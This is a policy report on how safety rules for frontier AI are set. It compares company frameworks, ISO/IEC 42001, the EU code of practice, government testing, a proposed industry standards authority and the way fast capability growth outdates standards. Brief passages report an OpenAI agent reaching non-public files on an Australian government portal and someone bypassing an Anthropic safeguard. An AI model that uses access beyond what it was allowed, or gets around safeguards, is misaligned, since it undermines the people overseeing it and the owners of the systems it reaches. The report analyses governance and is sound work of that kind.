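The AI Act's harmonised standards do not cover general-purpose models, and no consensus standard elsewhere appears to set a safety limit for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models write most of the rules they follow. The rest come from a European code of practice, agreements with government testers and a few state laws.

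### Company safety frameworks

In September 2023, AI companies began publishing policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do if a model proved dangerous. Sixteen companies promised such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere.

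These safety frameworks share a design. A company names the capabilities that worry it most, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It sets a threshold for each and tests what a new model can do, using capability evaluations, to see whether it has reached any threshold. If so, the company has to guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) more closely against theft, and add safeguards against misuse before release. Most frameworks also make somebody responsible for compliance and describe when the company would halt deployment or development.

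Companies express most thresholds in words. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's framework required stronger protection for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's framework asked whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Each company chose its own tests for whether a model had crossed a threshold.

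How a company runs a test can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each hacking task in one attempt. With five independent attempts per task, it will solve about 67% of them (1 − 0.8⁵). If two companies both set the danger line at 50%, the one that allows a single attempt will place the model below the line, and the one that allows five will place it above. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a playbook for outside evaluations under which evaluators should disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. Readers could then see why two scores differ, but companies could still use different numbers of attempts.

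A company can also change its framework without anyone else's consent. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision is understandable, since one careful company can't remove a danger that a competitor has already released, but it also lets the least careful developer lower protection at other companies.

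California has required large developers to have a framework since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the requirements differ. New York will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, and Illinois adds independent audits. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

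California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but lets the developer set the thresholds. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a committee wrote a consensus standard for capability evaluations, it would therefore have some legal effect in California.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

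The best-known consensus standard for AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission judged unsuitable for the AI Act. Under it, a company must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess its systems against them and decide how to treat the risks it finds. It must assess the possible consequences for individuals, groups and society as well as for itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave out any of them if it can justify doing so.

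ISO/IEC 42001 does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks by autonomous agents or loss of human control as risks that a company must consider. It sets no capability threshold, requires no particular capability evaluation and gives no conditions for withholding a model. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, which is evidence that it has a working management system. But an auditor could also certify a developer with much more dangerous models if the developer had assessed the danger and accepted it under its own criteria.

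An Oxford memo, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. It describes the standards as based on decades of practice and reviewed every few years. Companies have been writing frontier safety frameworks only since 2023. These frameworks specify dangers and thresholds that are missing from ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires companies to conduct routine internal audits and correct failures, which a young company might neglect to do.

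### What the companies agree among themselves

The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices, supports standards development, advances research and helps its members share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its technical reports cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside evaluation. They are useful because the members' engineers have tested models that few outsiders can examine. But the reports are not binding, so a member can ignore one it disagrees with.

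On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check the controls, to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices.

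Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. After a later meeting, on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Six companies, each with its own auditor and internal standards, could all meet those deadlines and still offer quite different levels of protection.

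The same companies also work with formal standards bodies. OpenAI takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) describes broader guidelines for responsible AI development, which the Ditchley Foundation published on 4 December 2026 at a meeting of the major AI companies in Britain.

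### The EU code of practice

The AI Act imposes duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers whose models could cause harm on a very large scale. Lawmakers told the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, to arrange a code of practice rather than wait for harmonised standards. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. The work began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. The process took a little over nine months, compared with 38 months for EN 18286.

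Its safety chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must write a safety framework, evaluate its models, protect their weights, and usually bring in independent evaluators. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. The signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify that decision to the AI Office. This is stricter than a framework the company can rewrite at will, because a public authority sees the reasoning and can dispute it.

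Providers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the code. Until a harmonised standard is available, signatories may use the code to show that they comply, while other providers must show it another way. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give a presumption of conformity. OpenAI announced that it would sign and then, in a letter to California's governor (OpenAI (2025)), recommended that the state align its rules with international ones such as the code. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

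### Government testers

The US standards agency NIST has a centre that tests frontier models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now called CAISSI. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. OpenAI says testing by the American centre and its British counterpart led to concrete improvements in its systems. The agreements are voluntary and do not require a model to achieve any particular result.

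In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government can spend up to a month examining the national security risks of the most advanced AI systems before their release. Newsday (2026) notes that developers may decline this review. The framework for carrying out the order was still not public in early September, when a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process and called on the government to develop the rules openly.

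Officials can also act without any framework. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) recounts that a federal directive in June required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The episode raised questions about the government's evidence and how that evidence could be reviewed.

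The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government but does not regulate the companies that make them. In October 2026 it issued a statement on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Issuing such statements may be the most practical way for government testers to help a standards committee, because the committee would then have less to draft, and drafting was the slowest stage of producing EN 18286.

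### How these sources compare with a consensus body

The table applies OMB's five criteria for a voluntary consensus standards body. It covers only what the procedures guarantee, so a company that happened to consult outsiders would still get a "no" for openness.

| Source | Openness | Balance | Due process | Appeal | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | No | No | No | No | No |
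| Frontier Model Forum reports | No | No | No | No | Members only |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | Signatories only |
| EU code of practice | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| CAISSI testing agreements | No | No | No | No | The two parties only |
| UK institute's statement | No | No | No | No | No |

The EU code comes closest to a voluntary consensus standard. Its drafters took comments from many kinds of participant, but model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The drafters did not have to answer each objection in writing or show that they had reached general agreement. A campaign group or company that disliked the final text could not appeal.

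A rule can score low here and still be strict. A company can adopt a strict threshold in an afternoon, whereas UL's balanced committee voted down a saw brake that its own engineers favoured. But outsiders can't insist on the threshold. If the company later weakens it, nobody has a right to see the objections or get a reasoned reply, and the people a failure would harm have no vote.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

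The most ambitious plan for shared rules came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a new American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members, who are US brokers, and polices them.

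Under his plan, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain levels on them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities and of behaviour such as deception. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would initially design them with the developers, but would later keep some of its own tests secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the procedure had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

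Industry would provide most of the body's money, because testing needs expensive computers and well-paid specialists. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

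Other company leaders wanted different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block a release from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

By 20 July the Trump administration was considering a FINRA-like independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the order had stalled without enough support inside the administration.

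In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) said the company would develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support". OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

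*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained who else could join, how members would vote or what would happen to a member that broke the rules. The table compares the plan with what it is modeled on.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority as reported |
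|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal government | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first | Not announced |
| Rule changes | SEC approves most of them after public comment | Not specified | Not announced |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not announced |
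| Appeal | To the SEC, then the courts | Not specified | Not announced |

Reports have conflicted on whether the Authority has launched. The companies' own pages describe what they intend to do. In his September article, Lehane promises future work with other developers. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation. He also cites the White House accord as support for industry-wide use of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. No launch announcement from the three companies had surfaced by early December, so the Authority was probably still a plan. Its target date had not yet passed.

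### Objections to the Authority

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the project, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails and has published its own safety framework. The chief executive's objections, in a blog post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), were about who writes the rules, who may take part and whose interests the rules protect.

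Hassabis's proposal would partly address Cohere's complaint by exempting models below the frontier and reserving board seats for independent experts and open-source developers. The Authority has not committed to either measure. Cohere has an interest in complaining because it competes with the founders, but Hydrolevel's experience with the boiler code shows why a small competitor might worry. A test can also favour one company's methods unintentionally, for example by requiring a form of monitoring that only the largest developers have built. The founders could reduce suspicion by giving competitors and customers votes before writing the first test.

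Meta has preferred to leave responsibility with each firm. The White House accord takes this approach, starting from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step. A firm knows its own systems best, and it cannot blame a committee if it alone chose the safeguards. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Individual responsibility also doesn't help when a reckless competitor harms everyone, or when a company loses customers by being cautious. Lehane concedes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules", and wants public standards to replace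 this private system.

Competition law is a practical obstacle to cooperation on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He has suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, has expressed doubts about an exemption.

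Whether an antitrust exemption is needed depends on what the Authority does. Competitors can usually legally agree on a method for testing whether a model helps people make pathogens, as long as they don't use it to exclude rivals. An agreement to delay new models is much closer to an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law treats severely. The 2004 law that limits damages against standards bodies could protect the Authority, but not its members, if its procedures have OMB's five attributes. This gives the founders a financial reason, in addition to the public interest, to adopt open and balanced procedures.

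FINRA's critics can complain to the SEC, which can reject a weak rule or overturn an unfair penalty. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe SEC supervision as part of the model that Hassabis proposed to copy. The three companies also wanted federal oversight, but dropped it when the executive order stalled. Without a supervisor, the Authority would depend on the companies it judged for its budget. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that AI companies racing for customers and investors should not regulate themselves, and notes that Amodei's company was leading that race while preparing to go public.

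One reply is that a government supervisor might be worse. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models gives this argument some support. However, a body independent of the president may still depend on the companies that pay for it. Lehane offers a better defence, arguing that industry standards would complement mandatory rules rather than replace them. But until Congress passes such rules, there is no federal system to complement.

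The lack of legal power also limits the Authority's reach abroad. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval. The only reason Hassabis gave was access to the US market, which a private body can't withhold. Chinese developers, whose government has called for a global organisation open to every country, would have little reason to join.

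### Australia's mandatory standards

Australia has chosen to start with a regulator. In September 2026 its prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics portal. A government review found no access to sensitive personal data. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and announced that it would legislate safety and security requirements for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country.

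Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the planned duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
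- respond when the rules change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Although the government calls the rules the Australian AI Standards, they would be law rather than voluntary consensus standards, so companies could not opt out.

The plan has no draft bill or starting date. The government has yet to define a frontier company, set the penalties or specify what an independent evaluation must test. Much of the list resembles what the larger developers already promise in their frameworks, so the law's main immediate effect may be to make those promises enforceable. The regulator will still need technical criteria to distinguish good evaluations from poor ones. It could write them with the institute, take them from a standards committee or accept those used by the companies it regulates.

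## What happens when technology changes faster than a standard

Whoever writes Australia's technical criteria will also have to notice when the criteria stop working. A safety standard is obsolete when following it no longer gives the protection it was meant to give. It has then become less strict, even if its text is the same and as many firms comply as before.

Many old standards are out of date but not obsolete. A forklift built to the 1969 standard protects its driver about as well as it did then, although one built to a newer edition may protect the driver better. A boiler built with ASME's original divisor of five wastes steel but is still safe. People who follow an obsolete standard are worse off, because they rely on protection they don't have.

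### How Wi-Fi encryption failed

The 1999 edition of IEEE 802.11, the standard for wireless networks written by a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). Anyone nearby with a radio can pick up a wireless network's traffic, and WEP was meant to keep that traffic confidential. But that goal was vague, and outside cryptographers had done little to check the scheme before its release.

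WEP scrambles each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits. It generates the stream from the network's secret key and a 24-bit number that accompanies the packet. Two packets with the same number have the same stream, so an eavesdropper can combine them to cancel out the scrambling and learn how the two messages differ. There are about 16.8 million possible numbers, so a network sending 1,000 packets a second would use them all in less than five hours. If the equipment chose them at random, the chance of a repeat would reach 50% after about 4,800 packets, or about five seconds.

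The engineer Jesse Walker pointed out this weakness in the autumn of 2000. The following January, other researchers showed that an attacker could also alter encrypted messages without detection. In August 2001, three cryptographers published a much worse attack. Some packet numbers leaked information about the secret key, so anyone who recorded several million packets could work out the key. Another team had the attack running within a week. The attack was almost impossible to detect because it required only listening.

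An IEEE group was already developing a replacement, 802.11i, but the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry consortium that certifies that wireless products work together, got a fix to users first. In 2002 the Alliance introduced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), a subset of 802.11i, because it thought the industry could not wait (InternetNews, *802.11i Security Specification Finalized*). WPA became available in 2003 (reference article, *Wi-Fi Protected Access*). A Wi-Fi Alliance paper (2003) discussed other ways to secure a network, such as virtual private networks. The IEEE approved 802.11i on 24 June 2004 (Hachman, 2004, *Wi-Fi Security Spec Ratified*), 34 months after the August 2001 attack.

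The consortium was faster mainly because it released part of the committee's work early. The stopgap had to run on old chips, which limited its strength. An attacker could expect to forge a message after about 524,000 attempts, which is few by cryptographic standards. The designers therefore made equipment change its keys after a failed forgery and limited these changes to one a minute, so that a successful forgery would take about a year.

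Old equipment and settings remained in use long after that. In July 2005, thieves began breaking into the systems of the American retailer TJX, which still used WEP in some shops, and stole at least 45.7 million payment card numbers. TJX had other security weaknesses too. The card industry's security standard did not prohibit WEP altogether until 30 June 2010, almost nine years after the attack that broke it.

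WEP was a fairly easy case. Researchers could prove that it had failed, a strong replacement cipher existed, and manufacturers had new products to sell. The committee was also securing the same kind of network in 2004 as in 2001. An AI committee may find that the systems it set out to regulate have changed before it finishes its draft.

### How far AI can move in one standards cycle

If a measured ability doubles every d months and a standards cycle lasts T months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during the cycle. This factor depends heavily on d, and the best-known source for d is the time horizon, a measure that the testing organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025).

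METR first estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert. It then runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. In simplified form, the curve is:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should complete 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

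The length of task that the best AI models can finish, known as their time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After enlarging its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR on 20 November, contains the newest estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and the time horizon of the best models as about a working week.

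| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4.3 months | METR's trend since 2023 | 1.6 times | 6.9 times | 330 times |
| 4 months | Common round figure | 1.7 times | 8 times | 512 times |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 1.8 times | 10 times | 1,024 times |

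ISO ordinarily limits a cycle to 36 months, and an emergency amendment can take up to about three months. To finish a cycle before growth reaches tenfold, a committee would have to take less than d × log₂10 months, where d is the doubling time in months. That is about 23 months if d is seven, 13 if d is four and 12 if d is 3.6.

Small errors in the doubling time, d, have large effects. If the true doubling time is 10% shorter than four months, growth over three years is 1,024 times instead of 512, and if it is 10% longer, growth is about 290 times. Errors in the horizon matter less, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount cancels out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a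 systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not rule out that stronger experts attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

The doubling time, d, can also change. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Two economists' analysis in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggests that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.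 If d fell from four months to two halfway through a 36-month cycle, total growth would be about 11,600-fold.

### Why longer tasks do not mean proportionally more risk

A model's risk does not necessarily grow in proportion to its ability. If the tasks it can do grew 512-fold in length, from one hour to about 13 working weeks, it might not become 512 times as dangerous, because harm also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. The risk might hardly change over several doublings in task length, then jump when a model can do the one step that most amateurs had failed at in making a pathogen.

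Even as a measure of ability, the time horizon has no fixed unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI works like a temperature scale, on which each degree is the same size. Moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller advance than moving from one-week to two-week tasks.

METR's main tasks are also unusually well defined. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon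 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the best recent model came much closer to METR's minimum standard than any model had a year before.

AI's results on real work are also less impressive than its benchmark results. Naam used data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The estimate was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

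OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for estimating d on real work. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Treating these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and applying the type of curve METR uses gives the following rough estimates.

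| Required success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months | About 150 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | About 19 months | About 4 times |

The 80% row is especially uncertain because its horizons are far shorter than the tasks OpenAI measured, though 17 minutes is close to Naam's estimate. METR has found similar trends at both success rates on its own benchmark. If the trends do differ on real work, the right doubling time to use for a safety standard depends on the hazard. The 50% row is more relevant to a hacker who can easily retry, because the AI agent needs to succeed only occasionally. A hospital that wants to rely on an agent needs a success rate far above 80%, and reliability at that level may improve slowly.

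### Tests that expire

METR's own measure shows how quickly a test can become outdated. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours.

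METR announced an enlarged collection of test tasks on 29 January 2026, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. On 8 May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The improved test had started to become outdated in just over three months, slightly longer than a single 12-week vote at ISO.

Cybersecurity tests have followed a similar course. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. A model first beat the institute's small network in April 2026. In December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network, though nobody was defending it and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

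The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. If a standards committee had chosen 10% as a distant warning level in late 2025, a model would have passed it long before the committee could publish an ordinary standard.

The effect of an outdated test depends on how the standard uses it. Suppose developers must add safeguards to any model that passes a test of hacking ability. Once every new model passes, the rule applies to all of them, which may be unnecessarily strict for the weaker ones, and the test can no longer identify models that need even stronger safeguards. But if a standard tests whether a model's safeguards block a fixed list of attacks, developers will learn to block those attacks while criminals invent others. The test then becomes too lenient, because an unsafe model can easily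 pass it.

### Which parts of a specification age fastest

A standard's parts don't all wear out together. The lifetimes in this table are rough judgements based on the cases so far.

| Content | Example | What makes it age | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Definition of an AI agent | New kinds of system | Several years |
| Incident reporting and management duties | Who can stop a release | Changes in companies and laws | Several years |
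| Test methods | How many attempts a model gets | New tools and ways of using models | One or two years |
| Test tasks | A simulated company network | Models learn to solve them | Months |
| Numerical thresholds | Computation used in training | Better training methods and cheaper chips | Months to a few years |
| Named safeguards | A particular filter or encryption scheme | A successful attack | Unpredictable |

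At a February 2026 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum similarly argued that process standards should remain useful as models improve, while specific evaluations will need updating. Vocabulary also needs some updating. An Indian official who works with the ISO and IEC committee on AI said the committee had started by defining AI, moved on to generative AI and was now discussing agents.

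The parts of a standard that last longest also leave the most for each company to decide, as EN 18286 does. Mueller and Yoo, who defend private standards, accept that detailed specifications give developers clearer guidance but become obsolete sooner. *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* (White, 2026) quotes a related complaint from Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, that standards describe what good looks like but "they don't tell you how to measure good". A committee could make its standard last by leaving out every test and number, but the result would be much like ISO/IEC 42001.

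The AI Act's compute threshold shows how a fixed number can become outdated. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring heavier duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. A model with 200 billion weights and ten trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. Developers can calculate this before training starts, without testing what the model can do.

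The threshold can become too high for some models and too low for others. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months. After 36 months, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/23 as many, and avoid the presumption. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies train models above 10²⁵ operations that are well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would exclude those models but also more of the capable, efficient ones, while lowering it would bring more of both under the presumption. The threshold also omits the computation a model uses while answering, which can improve its results considerably.

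Lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. The Commission can amend the threshold or impose the heavier duties on a model below it, and a provider can argue that a model above it should be exempt from them. With these corrections, the threshold works reasonably well as a first filter, but it measures danger poorly.

### Ways to keep a standard current

**A stable core with replaceable annexes.** A committee can put definitions and duties in the main text, and tests and thresholds in annexes that it revises more often. At the February panel, Microsoft's representative called for modular standards of this kind. ISO already does something similar with its country codes, which a small agency updates without reissuing the whole standard. If a committee replaced an AI test annex every three months, the time horizon would grow less than twofold between versions, even at the fastest rate in METR's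 November figures.

However, country codes rarely cost anyone money, whereas an AI annex would contain the numbers that determine how strict the standard is. Companies could readily agree to a general core and save their objections for the annex. A consumer group that can barely afford one round of meetings every few years would face four rounds a year. If a small expert group approved the annexes instead, revision would be faster, but the wider committee would give up its vote on the most important content. In Europe, the presumption of conformity would also continue to apply to the old annex until the Commission listed the new one.

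A threshold can expire on a fixed date unless the committee renews it, which keeps a forgotten number from staying in force for decades, as OSHA's references to consensus standards did. But the term has to be short, because an ability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, the maximum life of an ANSI provisional standard.

Expiry dates also change who gains from a deadlock. A minority large enough to block a revision can normally keep the old rule in force. If the rule expires unless renewed, the same minority can abolish it by blocking renewal, so companies that would prefer no rule have an incentive to stall. A stricter fallback, such as requiring a government tester to examine every new model until the committee agrees on a new threshold, would reduce that incentive. But members who preferred government testing could then block agreement to get it.

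**Revision triggered by events.** A standard can state in advance what will force a review, such as a published attack that defeats a required safeguard or a model that solves 80% of the tasks in a test. Members may find it easier to agree on triggers early, before they know whose product will force a review. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, recommends updating standards in light of trends in incidents. It also warns that statistical models based on past losses will lag behind a technology that changes this quickly. Incidents are good triggers when harms are frequent and limited, but a review meant to prevent a catastrophe that may happen only once has to be triggered by a test result or a near miss.

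The person or panel that decides whether a triggering event has occurred gains power at the committee's expense, and needs evidence to make that decision. Mother Jones points out that outside researchers' access to AI companies still depends on the companies' own policies, so a developer could avoid a trigger by withholding the relevant result.

A revision also takes time to finish once it has started. In the Wi-Fi case, work on a replacement had begun before the August 2001 attack, so a trigger would have saved little time. The IEEE could have withdrawn its approval of WEP at once, but owners of old equipment would then have had no approved encryption, and even weak encryption stopped casual eavesdroppers. A committee that wants to suspend a broken safeguard quickly therefore needs to have a substitute ready.

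None of these remedies shortens the technical work of making a new test. METR holds no ballots and doesn't answer to national bodies, but it still took six and a half months after its May notice to publish results from a harder set of tasks. At the latest doubling time, the horizon would have grown about 3.5-fold in that period. Most of the human completion times in the new set were still estimates, because timing experts on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

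## The case for delegating AI safety specifications, premise by premise

Mueller and Yoo argue that even a standards committee that falls behind AI would do better than a legislature or a regulator. Auditors, courts and firms that build on each other's models all need detailed specifications, so somebody will have to write them. No real institution is expert, accountable, fast and cheap all at once, partly because the procedures that keep a body accountable also slow it down. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards bodies with real regulators. They borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's term "nirvana fallacy" for the mistake of rejecting an institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal.

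Proponents of delegation argue that industry has most of the expertise, and that open procedures can stop companies from using that expertise only for their own benefit. Committees can revise a standard faster than governments can revise a law, and companies in any country can adopt the result. Several standards can also compete, whereas everyone has to follow a bad regulation until the government changes it. The government would hold companies to their promises, police anticompetitive conduct and maintain the threat of regulation.

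Mueller and Yoo want the standards to remain voluntary, so their proposal stops short of delegation. Courts might still treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. If a government made the standards binding, more companies would follow them, but companies could no longer drop a bad standard for a better one. Mueller and Yoo claim that this freedom to switch is one of the main advantages of voluntary standards.

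### Who has the expertise

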